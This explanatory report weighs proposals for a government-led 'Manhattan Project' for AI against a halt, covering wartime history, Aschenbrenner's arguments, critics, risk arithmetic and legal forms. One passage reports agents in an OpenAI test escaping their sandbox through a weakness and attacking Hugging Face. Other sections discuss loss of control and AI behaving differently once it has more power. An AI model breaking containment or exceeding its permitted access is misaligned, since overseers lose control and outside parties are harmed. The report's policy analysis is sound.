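# Managing catastrophic AI risk without halting development: what advocates of a "Manhattan Project" for AI propose

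## What is being proposed, and by whom

Advocates of a "Manhattan Project for AI" want a government to direct the development of advanced artificial intelligence, or the research needed to make it safe, with something like the money and urgency that the United States gave the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The broader term "government-led programme" covers any such effort that a state directs, whoever owns the laboratories. Many supporters of such a programme believe AI poses a risk of catastrophe, as do many supporters of a halt, which means stopping the development of more capable AI in one country or by agreement among several.

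### The dangers and the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all such work. Writers do not always distinguish the two. The Washington Times (2024) quoted a congressional commission whose definition of AGI covers systems that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies and laboratories that train the most capable models of their time. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running a model takes computing power, or compute, which engineers often count in operations.

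Misuse means deliberately using a capable model to do harm. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons lists biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, market manipulation and the spread of false information among the harms that experts expect.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could follow from a failure of alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Gibbons describes a small case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a task its designers thought impossible. The agents ran in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet access. They built an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and split into teams. They then found a weakness that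 gave them internet access and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the information they needed.

Nobody can measure how likely a much larger version of the July break-in is. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which reports both remarks, criticises journalists for accepting such numbers because they come from people who build the technology. That criticism is partly fair, since the figure is a personal judgement, but the break-in did happen.

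War over AI could come before anyone has a superintelligence. A government that expects a rival's AI to make its weapons useless has a reason to attack while those weapons still work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that being only months ahead of the nearest rival might decide a military conflict. He also feared that the head of a private AI company could gain the means to overthrow the US government. A government programme would shift this danger to the state rather than remove it, because the government could use the same systems against its own citizens.

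### The wartime project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might yield a new kind of bomb and that Germany could be building one. The government set up a committee but did little. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central, waited months for $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The Army Corps of Engineers took over in 1942, with Britain and Canada as partners. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, most Americans were astonished to learn, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that an operation comparable in size to the car industry had existed.

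The Manhattan Project's managers did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so they pursued several at once. They enriched uranium in three ways at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium in reactors at Hanford, Washington. They initially left out one of the enrichment methods, liquid thermal diffusion, because they doubted it was feasible.

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak, according to a once-secret personnel report found by the historian Alex Wellerstein. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) explains that this figure understates the effort because people kept leaving. Construction work at Hanford lost a fifth of its workers every month. Around half a million people probably worked on the bomb before the war ended. Only a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that most people picture,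 while the rest mainly built and ran factories. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. Wellerstein's history, published as Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, puts that at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, depending on the conversion.

### A safety project and a race project

Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, noted that almost every week somebody called for a new Manhattan Project, for cancer, AIDS or solar power. When applied to AI, the phrase is also ambiguous. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, distinguished a project to advance AI from one to keep its development within safety guardrails.

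A safety project succeeds if it finds out how to keep powerful AI under control, even if another country builds AGI first, whereas the goal of a race project is for its own country to build AGI first. Safety researchers have reason to publish because they mostly gain when rivals adopt their methods, but a race project has reason to hide nearly everything. The two projects would also make different choices if a safety test and a training run competed for the same chips.

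The calls for safety projects came first, and officials later took up the race. The main steps, with the critics, were these:

- March to May 2023: An open letter asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Hundreds of leading figures in AI then signed a sentence that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* quotes.
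- May 2023: Samuel Hammond proposed a public-private safety project, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Days later Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) suggested a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should.
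- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to race to AGI.
- February 2025: Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".
- March 2025: Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that such a project could backfire, as Nolan reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025).
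- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case for a halt.
- November 2025: The White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, and likened it to the Manhattan Project.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. President Trump disagreed, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*.
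- September and October 2026: Gibbons and the economic historian Adam Tooze published their criticisms of the nuclear analogy.
- December 2026: Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* urged scientists to accept moral and political responsibility for what they build.

Some proposals do not fit neatly into this division. Hammond wanted the government to train models far beyond what companies could afford, including dangerous ones, in order to study them under tight security. That is safety research, but it would also produce the most capable AI in the world. Judd Rosenblatt's *How Trump can make AI safe*, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, openly called for a single project that would make AI reliable and keep America's technological edge. It therefore makes sense to judge a project less by its name than by what it would do when safety and speed conflict.

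### How far the analogy holds

The bomb project and AI development differ mainly in who makes the decisions and who pays. The US government began the bomb project, supervised it and controlled the technology afterwards, and an October 2026 opinion piece in Mint calls the bomb and AI "polar opposites" for that reason. The contrast can be overstated, because private firms did much of the work in the 1940s too. Wellerstein's peak figure is a count of contractors' employees. Aschenbrenner expected the government to deal with AI companies roughly as it deals with Boeing.

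Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In his newspaper column, he adds that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for regulation, people immediately suspected them of protecting a fragile monopoly. An official who orders a slowdown therefore has to confront investors as well as engineers, and will find it hardest to trust advice from the people who know the technology best.

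Tooze's second complaint is that people choose historical comparisons whose endings they can live with, and the Manhattan Project ended in victory. Its admirers talk less about Hiroshima. They also say little about Germany, whose leaders decided against a bomb programme in June 1942 for practical reasons. An essay in Common Dreams stresses that the supposed race, which justified the work and kept dissenting scientists at it, had largely ceased to be one. This suggests that a race project needs good intelligence about its rival and has to keep checking it, though it doesn't show that China is not racing now.

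The goal was also clearer in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project could test its bomb by detonating it, as it did in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Managers could compare their uranium methods by the amount of usable material each produced. There is no agreed test for when AGI has been achieved, as the commission's definition shows. Success is even harder to judge for a safety project, because a system that behaves well in every test may behave differently once it has more power or opportunity. The Salon essay compares building AI to growing a living thing, and says that nobody knows how to guarantee the result. Hiring many teams to try different methods at once, which worked well at Oak Ridge, helps less when nobody can tell which team has succeeded.

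AI models are also easier to copy than bombs. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still needed some 600,000 people to build its own bomb, by estimates that Wellerstein cites. Most of the difficulty lay in the factories. A thief who takes a model's weights skips the equivalent stage, training, and needs only enough compute to run the model. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, discussed in Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, argues that this matters for arms control, because inspectors can track and account for bomb material, while people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

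Gibbons focuses on how AI models are handled once they are built. The American military practises what it calls surety, which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, always in its own custody. AI companies, by contrast, make their money by distributing models as widely and quickly as they can. She mentions two exceptions. Anthropic at first shared its model Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted parties, so that they could repair weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed a release. Gibbons argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts say, they should be kept under the same surety as warheads, and she doubts that this is possible.

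Gibbons finds the comparison more useful when it comes to command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. People worry about both powers, but the president answers to voters, can be impeached or removed under the 25th Amendment, and depends on officers who may refuse an unlawful order. A chief executive answers mainly to investors. She concludes that oversight and regulation must cover every developer. Her criticism of the analogy therefore doesn't support leaving companies alone, and an advocate of a government-led programme could accept nearly all of it.

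The comparison with the Manhattan Project holds up rather well when it comes to developers' motives. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why scientists kept building a weapon they knew could wipe out humanity, and found reasons strikingly similar to those AI developers give today. Tallarita concludes from this that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will very probably build it. Advocates of a government-led programme expect much the same, and anyone arguing for a halt has to show that this expectation is wrong.

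### What an official would have to decide

The wartime example settles few of the practical matters. An official who had to set up such a programme, or judge somebody else's plan for one, would face these questions in roughly this order:

1. Is a government-led programme better than a halt, or than leaving the work to companies under ordinary regulation?
2. What form should it take, what law would authorise it, and how large should it be?
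3. How can it protect model weights and data centres from thieves and saboteurs?
4. Which research would make powerful AI safe, and what should count as proof? One answer is a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
5. Who may use a model, and when? Under staged deployment, developers widen access step by step, with a check before each step. They may also set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a required safeguard, report or stop.
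6. How can the programme gain time for safety work, and when should it spend its lead? Some plans would limit effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that it tracks capability more closely.
7. How will rival states respond, and could their response leave everyone less safe?
8. What should the programme share with allies, and what with rivals?
9. Who gives the orders, and who can overrule them?

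## The case for a government programme over a halt

Anyone who expects AI to bring catastrophe and still wants to build it has some explaining to do. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known attempt. His case for what he calls "The Project" has five premises:

1. Superintelligence is near, and a country that has it will dominate countries that do not.
2. If the United States stops, a rival will build it anyway, and the likeliest rival is China.
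3. Companies cannot protect their models and methods from a determined foreign intelligence service.
4. Competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and regulation moves too slowly to stop them.
5. Only a state can command such a powerful system and defend the country against other people's.

Only the claims about how near advanced AI is and about rivals are arguments against a halt. The claims about spies, competition and command are reasons to trust a government more than a company, and a government that wanted to stop AI development altogether could accept them all.

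### Predictions and recommendations

Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he called "descriptive", was that the government will take charge of AI whether or not anyone likes it. He expected events to unfold as they did in the pandemic. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. With AI, Aschenbrenner expected a few terrifying demonstrations, followed by a consensus in Washington and then a government programme. The leading laboratories would merge, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and the democracies would form a coalition.

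He recommended rather less. He said the government should start early, because spies will have stolen the secrets if it waits until the end, and that the Senate should confirm the programme's key officials. He also said somebody should work out how to make the programme competent, a problem that he said had received hardly any attention. But he also called the project "the only sane one" of the available options, which is a recommendation despite what he said about his main claim.

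The distinction matters because predicting something gives nobody a reason to want it, and because the predictions have a mixed record. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked them up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course. Most of the political ones had not, as there had been no merger, no coalition and no trillions from Congress, and export controls had loosened. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or beyond, so Aschenbrenner may yet be right. For now, an official can't treat the programme as inevitable, and the case for it depends on whether its premises are true.

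### Whether superintelligence is near and decisive

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. He calls the result an intelligence explosion and thinks it could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be, in the chapter *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because the leader could find and destroy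 its submarines and missile launchers first.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's dates were far too early because language models could not really reason. He pointed to GPT-4, which solved fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems correctly once they reached five digits. Those doubts now look weak. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many now expect AGI within a decade.

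Kannegieter's political warning has held up better. He wrote that leaders who believe a contest for survival will be over in a few years can justify almost anything, and he pointed to the red scares and the Vietnam War. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same forecast. This financial interest is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

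Short timelines do not favour a programme over a halt, since many people want a halt precisely because they expect superintelligence soon. Aschenbrenner differs from them in his claim about decisive advantage, which is less secure. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

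Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the claim but argue that it is a reason not to race. If progress is gradual, rivals keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. Only a sudden leap in ability would produce one, and developers are most likely to lose control during such a leap. A system that could defeat a superpower's army could presumably also defeat the army of the country that built it. Aschenbrenner's answer is that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the dangerous moment, but he does not explain how its leaders would recognise that moment.

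### Whether a rival would build it anyway

In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think China was making an all-out effort. He thought it would once its leaders grasped the stakes, and that it had a clear path. China could already make adequate chips, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the algorithms it lacked.

He called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks a ban on superintelligence would be like an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons. When the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. If everybody had gone down to zero, a country that secretly built a handful of bombs would have gained a great deal. Similarly, if a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, countries would be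 too tempted to start a secret crash programme and too afraid that somebody else already had.

Supporters of a halt reply that this kind of race would be hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, made this argument in Persuasion in June 2026. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. Countries in an agreement could monitor the chip supply and the data centres, and respond to violations with export controls or sanctions. Miotti concedes that the opportunity will not last, because better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make a superintelligence project too small to find.

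Miotti's favourite precedent, that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, is weaker than his point about chips. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building it, and several countries have built nuclear weapons since 1945.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner's reasoning about the race, which fits what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back provided that the other does too. In their example, two countries that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspectors could miss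 a lot and still provide that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on the lone racer scoring 2 points. If it scored 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. So the dispute is about whether winning alone is better than nobody racing. Katzke and Futerman say it is not, because the winner would still have risked war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. But leaders who share Aschenbrenner's optimism will race even if he is wrong, because governments act on what they believe.

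Some critics object to how Aschenbrenner writes as much as to what he predicts. Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" for the process by which somebody declares an issue a threat to survival, an audience agrees, and measures that ordinary politics would rule out become acceptable. People who see AI as a threat to humanity are likely to find shared limits sensible, while those who see a rival's AI as a threat to their nation tend to favour secrecy and speed and to regard a pause as surrender. On the critics' view, *Situational Awareness* encourages the second response and so helps to bring about the race it predicts. Aschenbrenner did hope to influence events, and Fortune (2025) compared his purpose with that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to rouse the American elite against the Soviet Union.

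Advocates answer that China's leaders can see from benchmark results that AI matters, with or without an American essay. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although by then Americans had been talking loudly about a race for more than two years and AI had improved enormously. Both sides expected an all-out Chinese effort, for different reasons, but neither the talk nor the progress had yet produced one. It could still come, and a formal American programme would provoke China much more than an essay would.

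### Spies, competition and command

Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone is almost enough to require a government project. If China steals a model's weights, the care that Americans took in training it no longer protects anyone. His chapter on security in *Situational Awareness* cites an unnamed expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if it made the theft its top priority, even after a crash effort by the companies to prevent it, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. Companies also have little incentive to improve security, because one that accepts a 10% slowdown to do so falls behind its competitors, even though the country would gain if they all accepted it. A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reported that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory,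 which would mean that security had not improved much.

This is a good argument for government protection but a weaker one for building faster, because a state can guard laboratories without running them, and a halt would need secure weights too. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* also points out that security strong enough to keep out a state would greatly slow all work, including safety research. A locked-down programme would therefore need a longer lead to do the same safety work.

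Aschenbrenner imagines officials who have ambiguous safety test results and a report that China has stolen the weights, and who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He doubts that a regulator could handle decisions like that, or that rival companies would agree to wait. A single programme would end the contest between American companies, but it could also replace it with a contest between countries, in which the losers fear for their survival. Aschenbrenner accepts that a neck-and-neck race would be the most dangerous outcome. His remedy is a lead of about two years, part of which the programme could use for safety work.

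On command, he argues that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". Katzke and Futerman answer that these restraints work because no small group can overpower everybody else. A superintelligence might give a few officials that ability, and a secret, hurried project would leave little time to design new restraints.

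### Whether anyone could control the result

When the US-China commission recommended its programme, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the idea a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He argued that any system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system, he argued, and a race would leave no time to find out. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, medicine and defence instead, so his position is narrower than a ban on AI progress in general.

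*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes several ways a race could end. The racers could reach an agreement, destroy each other's capacity to continue, or produce several superintelligences at once. A single winner could emerge and have to stop everyone else. In the worst ending, the AI wins. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a single winner who stays in control.

Tegmark overstated his case when he accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for implying that AGI was controllable, because the science isn't settled. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none. That uncertainty is too great to justify Tegmark's "almost inevitable". It is also too great to justify Aschenbrenner's claims, in *V. Parting Thoughts* of Situational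 Awareness, that the dangers are "manageable" and that calls for an indefinite pause are "clearly not the way". He offered little evidence for either claim.

The most detailed criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, whose researchers think superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it soon. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, concluded that a US national project would be very dangerous and was unlikely to achieve its goals. They listed seven ways for it to fail, roughly in the order in which they might happen:

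1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous capabilities.
3. The prospect of an intelligence explosion leads to sabotage or war.
4. Progress stalls, because compute runs short or current methods fall short of human intelligence.
5. The AI is misaligned, either because alignment is hard or because the developers rushed.
6. Superintelligence does not bring a decisive advantage. A rival might still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, for example.
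7. Government fails. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or leaders dare not use it at all.

To succeed, the project has to avoid all seven failures. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would succeed less than half the time. The 90% is only illustrative, since Barnett and Scher give no probabilities, and in reality the failures overlap. Not all of them are disasters, either. If progress stalls, superintelligence does not arrive, which would relieve most people who fear it. The list is therefore better evidence that the project would miss its target than that it would end in catastrophe.

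Barnett and Scher would start with an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere on demand. A worldwide halt would follow until researchers had good reason to believe they could safely continue, which might take decades. They rate a national project as carrying a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting misrule, and a low risk of misuse. They rate the halt as low risk on all of these except lasting misrule, which they rate as medium. These ratings are their own judgement, and they admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

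An advocate of a programme can fairly apply the halt advocates' method to the halt itself, which also depends on a long chain of conditions. Rivals have to agree to it, inspectors have to catch cheats, and the agreement has to outlast many changes of government while the hardware needed for cheating gets cheaper.

Both plans end in an international agreement, but Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get ahead first and then offer China a deal, while MIRI wants the deal before anyone gets ahead. A programme could also turn into a halt. Barnett and Scher note that one central project would be easier to stop than several companies, and could switch to designing the technology to enforce a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a project keep checking whether it is on course to control systems smarter than people, and that both technical staff and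 leaders be able to order an emergency pause. But stopping might require those in charge to give up their power just when they believed a rival was catching up.

### A worked comparison

Katzke and Futerman give a small example of how a government might reason. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, so it builds. The decision depends largely on that last judgement. If American leaders cared only about loss of control, and China ran the same 10% risk, holding back would carry a risk of just 2%.

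The comparison below uses invented numbers too. "Risk" means the chance of a catastrophe, from whatever cause, that everyone involved would consider equally bad.

Suppose the United States halts alone, and a rival then has an 80% chance of building superintelligence, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 32%. If a government-led programme would carry a 25% risk, the programme is safer. But if the programme alarms the rival and both sides hurry, its risk might rise to, say, 35%, and halting alone would then be safer.

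A joint halt would be much safer than either, with a risk of 5%, but the talks might fail. Suppose that failed talks leave a risk of 30%, because the United States has to start its programme late. If *p* is the chance that the talks succeed, the risk of trying them is 5% × *p* + 30% × (1 − *p*). This is lower than the programme's 25% if *p* is above 20%. Above that threshold, an official should try the talks first, even if they will probably fail.

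Changing one estimate at a time gives these results:

| What changes | Risk of the programme | Risk after failed talks | Risk under a joint halt | Chance of success that makes talks worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 30% | 5% | Above 20% |
| The programme is safer | 20% | 30% | 5% | Above 40% |
| The programme speeds up the race | 35% | 30% | 5% | Any |
| Failed talks waste more time | 25% | 35% | 5% | Above 33% |
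| Some countries cheat on the joint halt | 25% | 30% | 10% | Above 25% |

In this example, the choice depends mainly on the programme's own risk, the only estimate that affects both options. Changing it by five percentage points is enough to double the chance of success that talks need to be worth trying. The quality of the joint halt matters far less, although it takes up much of the debate about verification. Even an imperfectly enforced agreement would be worth pursuing if talks had a one-in-three chance of success.

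The programme's risk is the hardest number to estimate, because so much of it depends on how a rival would react. A government could more easily limit the harm from failed talks. It could secure its laboratories and learn to track chips while it negotiated, and it would need both for a halt anyway. If the talks then collapsed, it would have lost less time. But Beijing might see these preparations as the start of a race.

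## Choosing the form, legal basis and size of a programme

Money, ownership and control are separate, but people who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI often treat them as one. A government can spend billions on AI without gaining any say over how companies build it, and it can block a model's release without spending anything. The table below sorts six forms of government-led programme by how much the state takes over.

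| Form | Who decides what to build and release | Who owns the weights | Law it needs in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and contracts | The company, within the terms of the contract | The company | Money from Congress, and special authority for multiyear contracts |
| Equity stake | The company's board, where the state may or may not have a seat | The company | The company's consent, and authority to buy the shares |
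| Binding direction | The company, except where an official gives an order | The company | A statute that covers the particular order, such as export control law |
| Joint venture with contractors | A government office sets the goals and contractors do the work | Whoever the contract names | Money from Congress, contracting authority and secrecy rules |
| Merged laboratory | One director who answers to the government | The new laboratory | The companies' consent or a new statute, probably with relief from antitrust law |
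| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | A new statute, and compensation for the owners |

### What each form gives the state

Contracts are the easiest place to start because companies want the money. The state can pay for safety research that no company would fund on its own, and it can rent time on frontier models instead of building them. But its influence is limited to what a company agrees to in the contract. A research grant doesn't let officials delay a training run, and a company that earns most of its income elsewhere can turn down terms it dislikes.

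Shares may give a government profits but no control. In August 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel and received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A "golden share" may be worth almost nothing, but it carries a veto over certain decisions. The US government already has one in US Steel, according to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for golden shares that would let governments block AI companies' decisions when public safety is at risk, and other proposals for publicly held shares without votes. Somebody who mainly fears a catastrophe should prefer the golden share, because its veto could be used to stop a dangerous release.

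A government can issue binding orders to an AI developer without owning any shares in it, and the US government has already used such an order to keep a frontier developer's best models off the market. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, reported that Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026 to comply with an export control directive. At the end of the month, the company said it had clearance to restore them after addressing officials' safety concerns. The order concerned access by foreigners, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*, which adds that OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model that same month because the administration asked it to.

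Government orders are better at stopping work than at producing results. An official can forbid a company to release a model, but nobody can get alignment solved by ordering researchers to do it. Export control law governs who may receive a technology, so it largely does not cover a model that a company trains domestically and uses only internally.

Aschenbrenner had the joint venture on the defence-contractor model in mind when he mentioned Boeing, and the Manhattan Project itself came close to it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2024) describes a network that offers officials several templates, including commercial firms, non-profit research centres, university laboratories and government-owned factories. The government would set the requirements, pay for the work and decide who gets a security clearance, while the engineers stayed on company payrolls.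 The hard part of the negotiation would be deciding who controls the model's weights. If the state wanted them, it would have to pay for the company's most valuable product; otherwise the company could keep them and go on selling the model to other customers.

Governments do not usually take over the whole industry behind a weapon. A bomber depends on steel, electricity and computing that anybody can buy, and the air force keeps only the last few steps of production secret. If AI is a similar ingredient, the state could leave general models in private hands and secure only the military versions. This argument weakens as general models become more dangerous on their own, because anyone who steals the weights then has most of the weapon.

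A merged laboratory would end the race between American companies and pool their chips and staff. It would also remove a safeguard, because rival laboratories try different methods and have good reason to notice each other's mistakes. If the director of a merged laboratory wrongly believed that a model was safe, there might be nobody outside with enough knowledge to object.

Full nationalisation would give the state ownership as well as control, and it isn't obvious what it would gain from ownership besides the profits. It would also be very expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes. Avcioglu reports that investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a year of spending at the Apollo programme's peak rate would come to about $244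 billion in today's economy. Buying OpenAI at that valuation would cost as much as three and a half years of such spending. A president would also need authority from Congress, as the Supreme Court ruled after Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War.

For a safety project, contracts and the power to give orders would probably be enough. Researchers need access to the best models, and somebody has to be able to stop a release or a training run, but the state can arrange both without owning anything. Congress would have to extend the power to give orders so that it covers training. A merger makes sense mainly if officials think the race between American companies is the greatest danger, or if they want a training run bigger than any one company could manage. It is also easier to increase state control than to reduce it, since a government that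 regretted a merger could not easily recreate the competitors. Aschenbrenner's worry about spies is a reason to tighten security and pass the necessary laws early, neither of which requires a merger.

### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission left most of these choices open when it called for a project to race to AGI. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for, contains 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The report's definition of AGI matches the one quoted in The Washington Times, except that it uses "surpass" instead of "usurp".

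The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, to pay leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally votes money one year at a time, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre wants to know that its customer will still be paying in year four. The commissioners also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before those with the lower rating, DO, and DO orders before unrated ones. For example, a maker of electrical transformers with a two-year waiting list would have to fill the AI project's orders first.

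Although the commission spoke of a Manhattan Project, it proposed the mildest form in the table, plus priority treatment. Its recommendation does not mention safety, who would own the weights or who would be in command.

The commission's evidence was also thin. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found AGI mentioned only where the commissioners recommended that the United States race to build it. Lovely concluded that the commission had not shown that China was racing, but did not rule it out. The unanimous vote is also weak evidence of how strongly the members felt about the recommendation, since it covered the whole report. A year later, the commission's list of priorities began instead with a new agency for economic statecraft, according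 to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Priority ratings rest on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. People who want a government-led programme sometimes treat it as a master key, but it has lost several of its original powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical* lists seven original parts, or titles, of which four lapsed in 1953. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, confirmed that three were in effect in June 2025:

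- Title I covers priorities and allocations. Agencies can make companies put certain contracts first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities where national defence requires it, as GAO explains.
- Title III covers the expansion of productive capacity and supply. The government can use it to help pay for a factory that the market would not build.
- Title VII contains general provisions. They include a power to collect information from industry, and some protection from antitrust law for competitors who make voluntary agreements at the government's request.

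The antitrust protection in Title VII deserves more attention than it gets, because it might let frontier developers share safety methods or agree on a common delay without merging.

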